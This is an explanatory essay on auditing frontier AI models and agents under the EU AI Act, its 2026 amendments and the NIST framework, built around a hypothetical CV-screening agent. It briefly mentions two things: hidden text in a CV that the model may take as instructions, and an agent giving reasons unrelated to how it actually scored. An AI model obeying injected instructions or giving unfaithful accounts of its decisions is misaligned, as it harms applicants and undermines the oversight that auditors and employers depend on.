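# Can Frontier AI Models and AI Agents Be Audited as Regulation Requires?

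## What it means to audit an AI system, and why frontier models and agents are hard cases

An audit is a structured check of whether something meets a stated standard, done by someone outsiders have reason to trust. Company accounts are the most familiar example, but inspectors also audit nursing homes, organic farms and toy makers. Lawmakers now apply the idea to artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the developers of certain AI systems to document, test and log them, and to let authorities inspect them. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends many of the same practices.

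These demands suit a program whose makers wrote down its rules. It is much less clear that anyone can meet them for a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable available at the time. Agents, which are AI systems that plan, call software tools and carry out several steps without a person approving each one, are harder still to audit.

Suppose a European firm builds a recruitment agent on another company's frontier model. The agent reads CVs, ranks the candidates and emails them. The firm tells its customers that the agent treats men and women alike, and a customer wants someone to check this claim.

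### Claim, criterion, evidence, conclusion

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and judging from it how far an organisation meets a set of criteria. Accountants use almost the same scheme. Under the assurance framework of the IAASB (2021), the body that writes international auditing standards, a practitioner gathers enough evidence to state a conclusion that other people can rely on. Both schemes have four parts: a claim, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. For example, if a company claims a profit of €4 million, the criteria are the accounting rules that define profit, the evidence is invoices, contracts and bank records, and the conclusion is the auditor's opinion on whether the figure is materially wrong.

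The recruitment firm's claim has no criterion yet, because "treats men and women alike" can mean several things. ICAEW's guide for accountants, *The five elements*, lists five qualities of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) adds that a criterion must let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain.

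One candidate is the impact ratio, which New York City's Local Law 144 uses in the bias audits it requires for automated hiring tools. The ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the agent puts forward 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.8.

The ratio is easy to calculate but shows little on its own. In the procedure that Lam and colleagues propose, the auditor also asks which data went into the ratio, how the firm learned the applicants' sex and ethnicity, and whether "selected" means invited to interview or hired. In their example, a tool displays candidates in pages, and recruiters contact people on the first page far more often, so an auditor has to ask whether the chosen measure accounts for page position.

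An auditor can test the AI system directly or check tests that the firm ran, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues, who all list an affiliation with a firm that performs such audits, base their procedure on checking the client's tests because this costs less and because auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge them. Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. That protection matters a great deal for a system whose answers can shift with small changes in wording.

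On this scheme, a benchmark score is evidence, but someone must still specify which claim it bears on and what score would be good enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An evaluation measures a property of a model, a system or the organisation running it; verification confirms a specific claim; and an audit is a systematic process that draws on such work to give assurance.

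### Seeing a system, checking it and trusting it

Transparency is the availability of information about a system, including its design, data and use. Auditability is how well an outsider can check claims about the system against evidence and a stated criterion. Inspectability is how well people can observe and understand the system's parts and workings.

Being able to audit a system is different from being able to see inside it. An inspector can check the accuracy of a sealed household electricity meter against a reference instrument without seeing the meter's workings. By contrast, if a developer publishes every number inside an AI model, anyone can download the model, but nobody can tell from those numbers alone how it will treat a given CV.

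Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) hold in *Can AI be Auditable* that a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable, provided that documents, logs and access make outside scrutiny possible. They also count the opacity of large models among the main technical barriers to auditing. These positions are compatible, but opacity limits what outside scrutiny can establish. Testing a sealed meter works because the meter has one job and a narrow range of inputs, so a reading that is right at ten loads is very probably right at the loads in between. A language model accepts any text, so good behaviour on ten thousand CVs is evidence about similar CVs but much weaker evidence about an unusual one. An audit therefore depends more on how well its tests cover real use when the auditor can see less of the model's inner workings.

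Publishing more information would not close the gap either. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take experts to interpret. They therefore want independent auditors to examine non-public material and report on it.

Rules about AI mostly require a firm to produce something it can hand over, such as a document, a test result, a log or an explanation. Producing these is formal compliance. Substantive assurance is justified confidence that the system behaves as the rule intends. The recruitment firm could calculate its impact ratio correctly, publish it on time and still sell an agent that marks down applicants with career breaks. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case in which a good result obscured a different failing. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy under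 a civil liberties group's test method, but that result did not address the legal actions over how the company had obtained its images of faces.

Auditors have long faced a version of this problem. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower job that auditors have. Formal compliance still has some value, because investigators can examine a log only if someone kept it.

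### Who does the checking

The recruitment firm's own staff can do an internal, or first-party, audit of the agent before release. An employer thinking of buying the agent can do a second-party audit as a contractual partner. An independent organisation can do a third-party audit, and ISO also classes inspections by regulators as third-party audits. Journalists and academics have exposed serious faults in AI products, but usually without access to the system or an agreed standard, and by convention their investigations do not count as audits.

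Sources differ in how they treat auditors paid by the organisation they audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires it, and reserves "third-party" for auditors the organisation does not hire. Lam and colleagues allow the audited company to pay the auditor if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

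Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit's particular arrangements matter more than its name. One of their cases is the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which makes recruitment software. They cite the reporting of that audit as a sign that a company can distort a consultant's work when it controls publication. The useful things to know about any auditor are who chose it, who pays it and who decides what the public can read.

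### Where a model's behaviour comes from

All of this assumes that an auditor can trace a result to what produced it. With a ledger, the auditor picks a figure, finds the entries that add up to it, and asks for the invoice behind each entry. Conventional software allows similar tracing. If an older recruitment program rejects an applicant for having under three years' experience, a programmer can find the line of code that applies this rule and ask who wrote it and why.

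A large language model is a long calculation with no such line. Software cuts the text into small pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic to get a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them.

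A training program sets the model's weights automatically, starting from random values. It feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, works out which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and shifts every weight slightly that way. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds adjust the weights towards other targets, such as answers that people rated highly or tasks with a checkable result. The result is a set of weights that does well on those targets. Developers choose the data, the targets and the ratings, and they may write down principles that they want the model to follow, but nobody writes the procedure the model will use to rank a CV.

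A person with full access can read every weight and record the activations, the intermediate numbers that the calculation produces for one particular input. The weights stay the same until someone trains the model further, but the activations differ with each CV. An auditor could therefore have a complete record of the arithmetic behind a rejection and still not know the reason for it. Researchers can find some meaning in activations, but they cannot yet fully explain why a frontier model produced one answer and not another.

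In some respects, frontier models differ from ordinary software only in degree. Large conventional programs run to millions of lines and also contain faults that nobody foresaw. But a person wrote each rule for some purpose, and tracing a fault back usually leads to a decision that someone can defend or correct.

### From model to agent

A model on its own turns an input into an output. People use a system, which is the model together with the software, instructions and data around it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act does not define agents. In law an agent is an AI system, with duties separate from those on the model inside it. In practice, according to the paper, agents differ from other AI systems in that they break a goal into steps, call outside tools, act between approvals, change things outside themselves and adjust their plans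 to the results.

Most agents run in a loop. The surrounding software sends the model a goal, a list of available tools and the record so far. The model returns text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the task ends or the run reaches a limit. One run of the recruitment agent might open an application, search the employer's database, write a score and send an email.

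Every addition gives the auditor more to trace. If the agent keeps notes from earlier runs, it may score two identical CVs differently on Monday and Friday. A CV can contain hidden text that the model treats as an instruction. The agent may also hand a subtask, such as confirming a degree, to another company's agent, whose records the recruitment firm never sees. And where a poor score would once only have been shown to a recruiter, the agent can now send the candidate a rejection.

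Tests of the model alone miss all of this. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole from one part examined in isolation. Conversely, they say, an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model or system as well. The recruitment firm can test its own agent thoroughly and still have to rely on claims about the model that it cannot check.

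Splitting the agent into modules would not simplify its legal position. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat linked AI systems as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together, and explicitly extend this to agents that coordinate through linked actions.

### Three companies behind one rejection

The recruitment agent involves three companies. A model developer trains the frontier model and supplies access to it, which makes it the provider of a general-purpose AI model under the AI Act. The European firm adds the instructions, tools and memory and sells the agent to employers under its own name, so it is the provider of the AI system. An employer that uses the agent to fill vacancies is the deployer.

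| Company | Role | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of the general-purpose model | Weights, training data, its own test results, model updates |
| European firm | Provider of the recruitment agent | Instructions, tools, memory, tests of the whole agent |
| Employer | Deployer | Job requirements, human review, records of who was hired |

If the European firm uses the agent to recruit its own staff, it is both provider and deployer. An employer can also become a provider without training any model. The legal commentary *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates its own agent to sift CVs. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to anyone who makes a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its intended purpose.

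The AI Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, which brings the Act's strictest duties on documentation, testing and logging. The European Commission places tools that score and rank applicants in this class even when recruiters can overrule the ranking.

Suppose the agent ranks an applicant 41st of 60 and emails a rejection. An auditor would want to know which version of the model ran that day, what instructions the firm had given it, what the agent read besides the CV, and whether anyone at the employer looked at the ranking before the email went out. The auditor would also want to know whether the same CV would have placed higher under a man's name, or without the gap in 2021. If the agent gave a reason for its score, the auditor would want to know whether that reason was related to how the score was actually calculated.

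The employer can answer for the human review, and the firm can rerun the agent on altered CVs. The developer holds the facts about the model's training, but it has no contract with the applicant and may treat those facts as trade secrets. All three companies may be unable to tell whether the stated reason was the real one, even with access to every log and weight.

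## What the EU AI Act requires to be documented, logged and tested

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply to the European firm that sells the recruitment agent and the employers that use it, while its rules on general-purpose models apply to the developer whose model runs inside the agent. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, shows both sets of rules as amended in July 2026. The amendments gave the firm and its customers until 2 December 2027 to comply with the high-risk rules. Duties on new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

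### The technical file

Before the firm can sell the agent, Article 11 requires it to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities enough information to assess it. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. For the recruitment agent they would include:

- the agent's intended purpose, its version and the other software it works with
- how the firm used, integrated or modified models and tools from other companies
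- the general logic of the system, the main design choices and what the system optimises for
- the origin and main characteristics of the training data, and how someone labelled and cleaned it
- the test procedures and metrics, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the expected accuracy, including accuracy for particular groups of people, and foreseeable unintended outcomes
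- the arrangements for human oversight, risk management and monitoring after release

The firm must keep this file up to date and keep it available to authorities for ten years after the agent goes on the market. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must provide.

Annex IV requires the information it lists only "as applicable", and information about training data only "where relevant". These qualifications matter to a firm that has never trained a model, because it can fully describe its own instructions, tools and tests but can only repeat what the model's developer has disclosed about training data.

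Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for design, testing, data handling, incident reporting and record-keeping, and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for each. An inspector can check most of this without running the agent.

### Tests against thresholds that the provider sets

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for the whole life of the system. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. As part of this process, the provider must test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose.

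The Act does not specify a metric or a threshold for hiring. The recruitment firm could choose the impact ratio and require it to stay above 0.8 in 95 of every 100 test batches, or it could choose another measure of fairness. The firm therefore makes the claim being audited and sets the criterion for judging it, at least until an authority disagrees. The rule still has some force, because a firm that fixes its threshold beforehand cannot switch to a more lenient one after seeing the results. Thresholds stated as probabilities also suit a language model, which may score the same CV differently on two runs.

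Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the accuracy level and its metrics in the instructions for use. Parts of this article fit agents well. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors arising from interaction with people or other systems, and it must resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate its output, for example by hiding instructions to the model in a CV.

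Article 10 requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A firm that trains a small model on past job applications can inspect those applications, but the recruitment firm can inspect only its test set.

### Logs, instructions and human oversight

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the deployer monitor how the system operates. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for hiring, so whether the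 recruitment agent must log every tool call, or everything it read besides the CV, depends on what level of traceability is "appropriate to the intended purpose".

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. If an applicant complains after eight months, both companies could therefore have lawfully deleted the record of the decision, although the technical file still exists. The articles do not cover records that the model developer keeps on its own servers, because the developer is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment agent.

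Article 13 covers what the employer receives. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions. These state the system's intended purpose, tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. They must also describe any technical capability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". This duty is modest given the reasons for the law. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, justifies the rules partly on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, and gives unfair treatment in hiring as an example.

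Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must stay aware that people tend to rely too readily on a machine's answers. The provider builds in the oversight measures or specifies them, and the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

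Employers must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. The Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems, so a private company hiring its own staff would normally not have to do one.

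### Who assesses the system before release

A provider must carry out a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. For hiring tools, Article 43 gives this task to the provider itself. Annex VI sets out the procedure in three steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements.
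3. It verifies that the design and development process and the monitoring plan match the documentation.

The firm then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking, and registers itself and the agent in an EU database. This is a first-party audit, and the agent can reach its first customer before any outsider has read the file.

Except for biometrics, providers follow the same internal procedure for the other uses on the Act's list: critical infrastructure, education, essential services such as credit scoring, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A provider of a biometric system may choose the internal procedure only if it has applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. For AI in products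 such as lifts, toys and medical devices, providers follow the assessment procedure in the law on each product.

The notified body's procedure, in Annex VII, is much closer to what most people would call an audit. The body examines the technical documentation, can obtain the training and test data, and can demand more tests or run its own. If everything else proves insufficient, it may also examine the trained model, including its parameters. It returns for periodic audits. The Commission can extend this procedure to hiring and the other self-assessed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

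### After release

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a monitoring plan in the technical file. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems. For the recruitment agent, this could mean its interaction with the outside agent that confirms degrees.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the agent could count. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the agent and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is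 ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The recruitment firm can keep its own instructions and tools unchanged, but it can't do the same for the model if the developer decides when to retire a version.

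National market surveillance authorities can obtain the logs under Article 21, and Article 74 gives them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data where they need it. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess conformity and checks based on data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The recruitment agent's source code includes only the software around the model, not the weights that determine a score.

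### What the model developer must document

Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose models. Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. The summary follows a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The documentation for the authorities and the information for firms do not have to be public.

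Annex XI lists what the developer must have ready for the AI Office, and Annex XII lists what it must give to firms such as the recruitment company. The two lists differ considerably in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text.

| Information about the model | For the AI Office, on request | For firms that build on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, licence | Yes | Yes |
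| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type, origin and curation of training data | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data, how the developer obtained it, methods for detecting bias | Yes | Not listed |
| Training methods, design choices, what the model optimises for | Yes | Not listed |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | Not listed |
| Evaluation results | Yes, with more detail for systemic-risk models | Not listed |

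The right-hand column lists the minimum. Article 53 also requires the information to give firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to enable them to meet their own obligations. A recruitment firm could argue that it therefore needs the developer's results on gender bias. The developer could reply that the same article protects trade secrets.

Developers that release a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare either set of technical documents, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which put it in the systemic-risk class, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. The developer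 may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Article 55 places four more duties on providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Article 55 does not require an outside evaluator. Its tests also target large-scale risks rather than the bias the recruitment firm needs to test for, so a model could pass them all and still rank women's CVs lower.

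### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act gives little detail on how a developer should carry out these duties. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out specific commitments. Providers may rely on the Code to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and those that do not sign it must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance.

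The Code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which combines the information in Annexes XI and XII. The form marks whether each entry is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or firms that build on the model.

The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. It commits a developer to write a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how the company identifies, analyses and limits systemic risks and decides whether a level of risk is acceptable. The framework must also show who inside the company is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this commitment into four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. According to the paper, the allocation of these responsibilities is the part of the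 commitment that most needs clarification. The paper includes a detailed checklist for developers.

For each model, the developer also prepares a Model Report and normally gives it to the AI Office by the time of release. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Of the documents the EU rules call for, this report is the closest to an argument that an auditor could test, because it connects evidence to a conclusion.

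The Code also goes beyond Article 55 by committing developers to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. A developer may skip outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also do so if it searched early and still failed to find qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are understandable in a field with few evaluators and frequent releases, but they leave the developer to make the initial judgement on whether it needs outside scrutiny.

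### The 2026 amendments and the new timetable

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed many of the Act's dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the high-risk duties for hiring tools and the other listed uses by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year.

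| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency towards users, and fines for model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market; new bans on AI-generated sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
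| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The Act's duties on monitoring and incident reports have little practical effect on hiring tools before December 2027. The articles that set out these duties were not postponed, but they cover high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems applies only from the later dates.

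Article 111 could matter more to the recruitment firm than the delay itself. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. If the firm releases its agent in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes after that, it may never have to write the technical file. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change.

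The Omnibus also changed some of the duties. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office and a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which would help a firm that wants to compare rankings by ethnicity. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but now has until September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also due in February 2026, but were still a draft when the law firm Arthur Cox reviewed them.

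Some rules already apply to the recruitment agent. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in July, and its press release (2026) on the transparency rules lists AI agents alongside chatbots. An applicant who exchanges emails with the agent should therefore already be told that it is an AI system, although the rules on how the agent ranks that applicant do not apply for another year.

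The Commission can now also enforce the rules on general-purpose models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first test of those powers.

### Standards that would say what "appropriate" means

Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" leave much open, and EU product law usually settles such matters with harmonised standards. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write a standard, and once the Official Journal cites it, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. For the AI Act, the Commission made this request as M/613, and a joint technical committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the standards. They were still drafts when Nannini and colleagues examined them in April 2026.

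Without a standard to follow, the recruitment firm has to describe in its technical file the solutions it adopted to meet each requirement. It may still assess its own compliance, whereas a provider of biometric systems must use a notified body when standards are missing. The provider of a hiring system therefore both devises the method and judges the result, and an authority that later disagrees has no agreed benchmark to cite.

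The Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" in place of the standards, but only if the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline or delivered inadequate standards. It must also expect that no standard will be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period.

### One agent under two sets of rules

Standards may not settle how these requirements apply to agents. Nannini and colleagues found that the draft standards, like the Act, do not treat agents as a separate category with its own rules.

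The European Commission considers the AI Act's existing categories enough to cover agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on its official help site, explains that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and usually counts as an AI system because it has some form of interface. The rules for both models and systems therefore apply. *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*, a May 2026 note by the law firm ECIJA, reported that the Commission had confirmed the Act covers agents.

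For models, the European Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as a systemic risk, and that the Code of Practice requires developers to consider agentic use in their risk management. It also calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical work on evaluating their safety and security. These statements help clarify which rules apply, but they do not specify how a provider should test or log a system that chooses its own steps.

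The 2026 amendments introduced the word "agentic" into the Act in a new Annex XIV, which gives codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body is competent to assess. The annex lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies. The recruitment agent is a hiring tool, so it will not go to a notified body.

Under the two sets of rules, the developer keeps a file on the model in general for the AI Office, and the firm keeps a file on the recruitment agent for national authorities. Article 25 is meant to connect the two files by requiring the firm and its suppliers, including the model's supplier, to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The Act leaves the details to the parties, and a small software company has little bargaining power against a frontier developer.

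An employer that turns a general-purpose assistant into a CV-screening tool becomes a provider. The company that supplied the assistant must normally hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. But it has no such duty if it clearly stated that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

Supervision is also split, because the recruitment agent and the model come from different companies. A national authority supervises the agent, and the AI Office supervises the model. If the model developer had built and sold the agent itself, the AI Office would supervise both. If the national authority cannot obtain the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to get it, and the AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

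In the hiring example, the agent ranked an applicant 41st of 60. Once the high-risk duties apply, the firm's file should contain the agent's design and its test results for men and women, and the employer should be able to name the person responsible for oversight. The logs may show which version of the model ran and what it read, if the firm decided that a suitable level of traceability included those details. Neither the firm nor the employer has to document whether the reason the agent gave for the score was the one that produced it.

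## What the NIST framework and US laws ask for, and the assumptions they share with the EU

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. If the recruitment firm sold its agent to American employers, it would deal with a voluntary federal framework that covers any AI system, and with state and local hiring rules such as New York City's Local Law 144. The developer of the model inside the agent would also come under new state laws on frontier models. These US texts require less than the EU's, but they rest on much the same assumptions about what an inspection can find.

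### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a guide for organisations of any size in any sector. It groups risk management into four functions.

| Function | What the organisation does | Example for the recruitment firm |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and limits on risk | Names the manager who can stop a release |
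| Map | Describes the system's purpose, setting and possible effects | Lists the people a bad ranking could harm |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | Compares the rankings of men and women |
| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead, and responds to risks and incidents | Switches off automatic rejection emails |

The functions contain 72 subcategories, most of which describe an outcome. The outcome in Measure 2.11, for instance, is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. An organisation may choose the subcategories that suit its needs and resources, and NIST does not intend them as a checklist. Each organisation also decides how much risk it will accept, within any legal limits.

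A firm can therefore truthfully say it uses the NIST framework after adopting a handful of subcategories. This tells a customer little unless the firm also lists those subcategories and the evidence for each. The framework's tool for this is a profile, which adapts the subcategories to one setting and can compare current practice with a target. NIST gives hiring as one example.

NIST planned to formally review the framework by 2028 and has started early. It is updating version 1.0 and will then update its online Playbook, according to a notice on *Measure*, a Playbook page that suggests actions for each subcategory.

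### Assessors, transparency and explanation

Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", independent assessors, or both. The recruitment firm could satisfy this by involving a colleague from another team. The Playbook also suggests checking whether the assessors have enough independence, standing and resources to do the job. It recommends looking beyond average results for clusters of serious failures, which a single impact ratio can hide.

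Measure 2.8 covers transparency indirectly, by having the organisation examine and document the risks associated with transparency and accountability. The recruitment firm could meet this subcategory by writing that it knows little about the model's training data and that this makes bias harder to trace, without learning anything more about the data. NIST acknowledges that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair, and to keep doing so as the system evolves.

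Measure 2.9 is more demanding. To meet it, the organisation explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets the system's output in its context. In NIST's terms, transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability can show why it made that decision and what the output means to the user.

For the applicant ranked 41st, good logs could show what happened, but not how the model arrived at the score. NIST suggests that organisations can often address interpretability problems by describing why the system made a particular recommendation. That advice works for a program with written rules, because the firm can check the description against them. When a language model describes its reasons, the description is more output from the same model, and the firm has no rules to check it against.

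NIST acknowledged these difficulties. It lists "inscrutability" among the obstacles to measuring risk and says it may result from the opaque nature of AI systems, poor documentation or inherent uncertainty. Better documentation would fix only the second. In an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software, NIST describes testing standards as underdeveloped and says developers cannot document AI practices to the standard expected of traditional software except in the simplest cases. It also notes that failures of large pre-trained models are harder to predict. NIST published this in January 2023, before most of today's agents existed, and agents have made each of these problems harder.

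### When a firm may write "not measured"

Measure 1.1 tells organisations to start with the most significant risks when choosing what to measure, and to properly document the risks or characteristics that "will not – or cannot – be measured". The Playbook also asks for a justification.

If the recruitment firm has no reliable way to tell whether the agent's stated reasons are the real ones, it can satisfy Measure 1.1 by writing this down and explaining that no accepted method exists. The words "will not" also cover a risk that the firm could measure but chooses not to, perhaps because the test would cost too much.

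The AI Act has no general provision like this for high-risk systems, whose providers must declare an accuracy level. A firm's written record that it could not measure accuracy would be good practice under the NIST framework but probably evidence of a breach under the Act. The difference is much smaller for explanations, because the Act qualifies its own duty on them with "where applicable".

The NIST framework is therefore easier to satisfy, which is only partly a weakness. When a firm records that it has not measured a risk, an auditor knows not to rely on the file for that risk. A firm that must report a result may instead run a weak test and report that, which leaves the auditor worse informed.

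Other subcategories also call for more than a firm admitting what it does not know. Under Measure 2.6, the firm demonstrates that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. Under Manage 1.1, it decides whether development or deployment should go ahead. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low. But the firm makes the final decision without needing outside agreement.

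### Newer guidance on generative models and agents

In 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions for each. One is "confabulation", when a model confidently states something false. Another arises when a firm uses components from other companies that it cannot properly trace or vet, as the recruitment firm does with its model. Like the main framework, the profile is voluntary.

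Two drafts from 2026 deal more directly with the evidence an auditor would see. The July draft, AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers the documents that developers publish and offers one template for datasets and another for models. NIST plans to submit the final version to the US committee that contributes to international AI standards, so it could eventually influence practice outside the United States.

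The model template has eight main fields, and only the one that identifies the model is required. Governance is recommended, and intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation and maintenance are optional. A developer could therefore publish a page that identifies the model but leaves out every test result, and correctly claim that the page conforms to the basic template.

A more detailed default profile recommends information on design, training and evaluation, but a document that leaves out recommended fields still conforms. Even in this profile, information about outside evaluations is optional. Amironesei and Dunietz made the templates flexible to suit very different organisations, and they expect companies to keep fuller records internally. They also allow others to write stricter profiles, so a regulator or a large customer could use the same template and make the evaluation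 field compulsory.

The draft's scope matters more for agents. It covers datasets and models but not whole systems, and it counts only a model's architecture and parameters as the model, so it excludes even a filter that screens the model's answers. Amironesei and Dunietz say the draft leaves out whole systems because practices for documenting them are less mature. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the advocacy group had asked NIST for clearer guidance on systems when it commented on an earlier outline.

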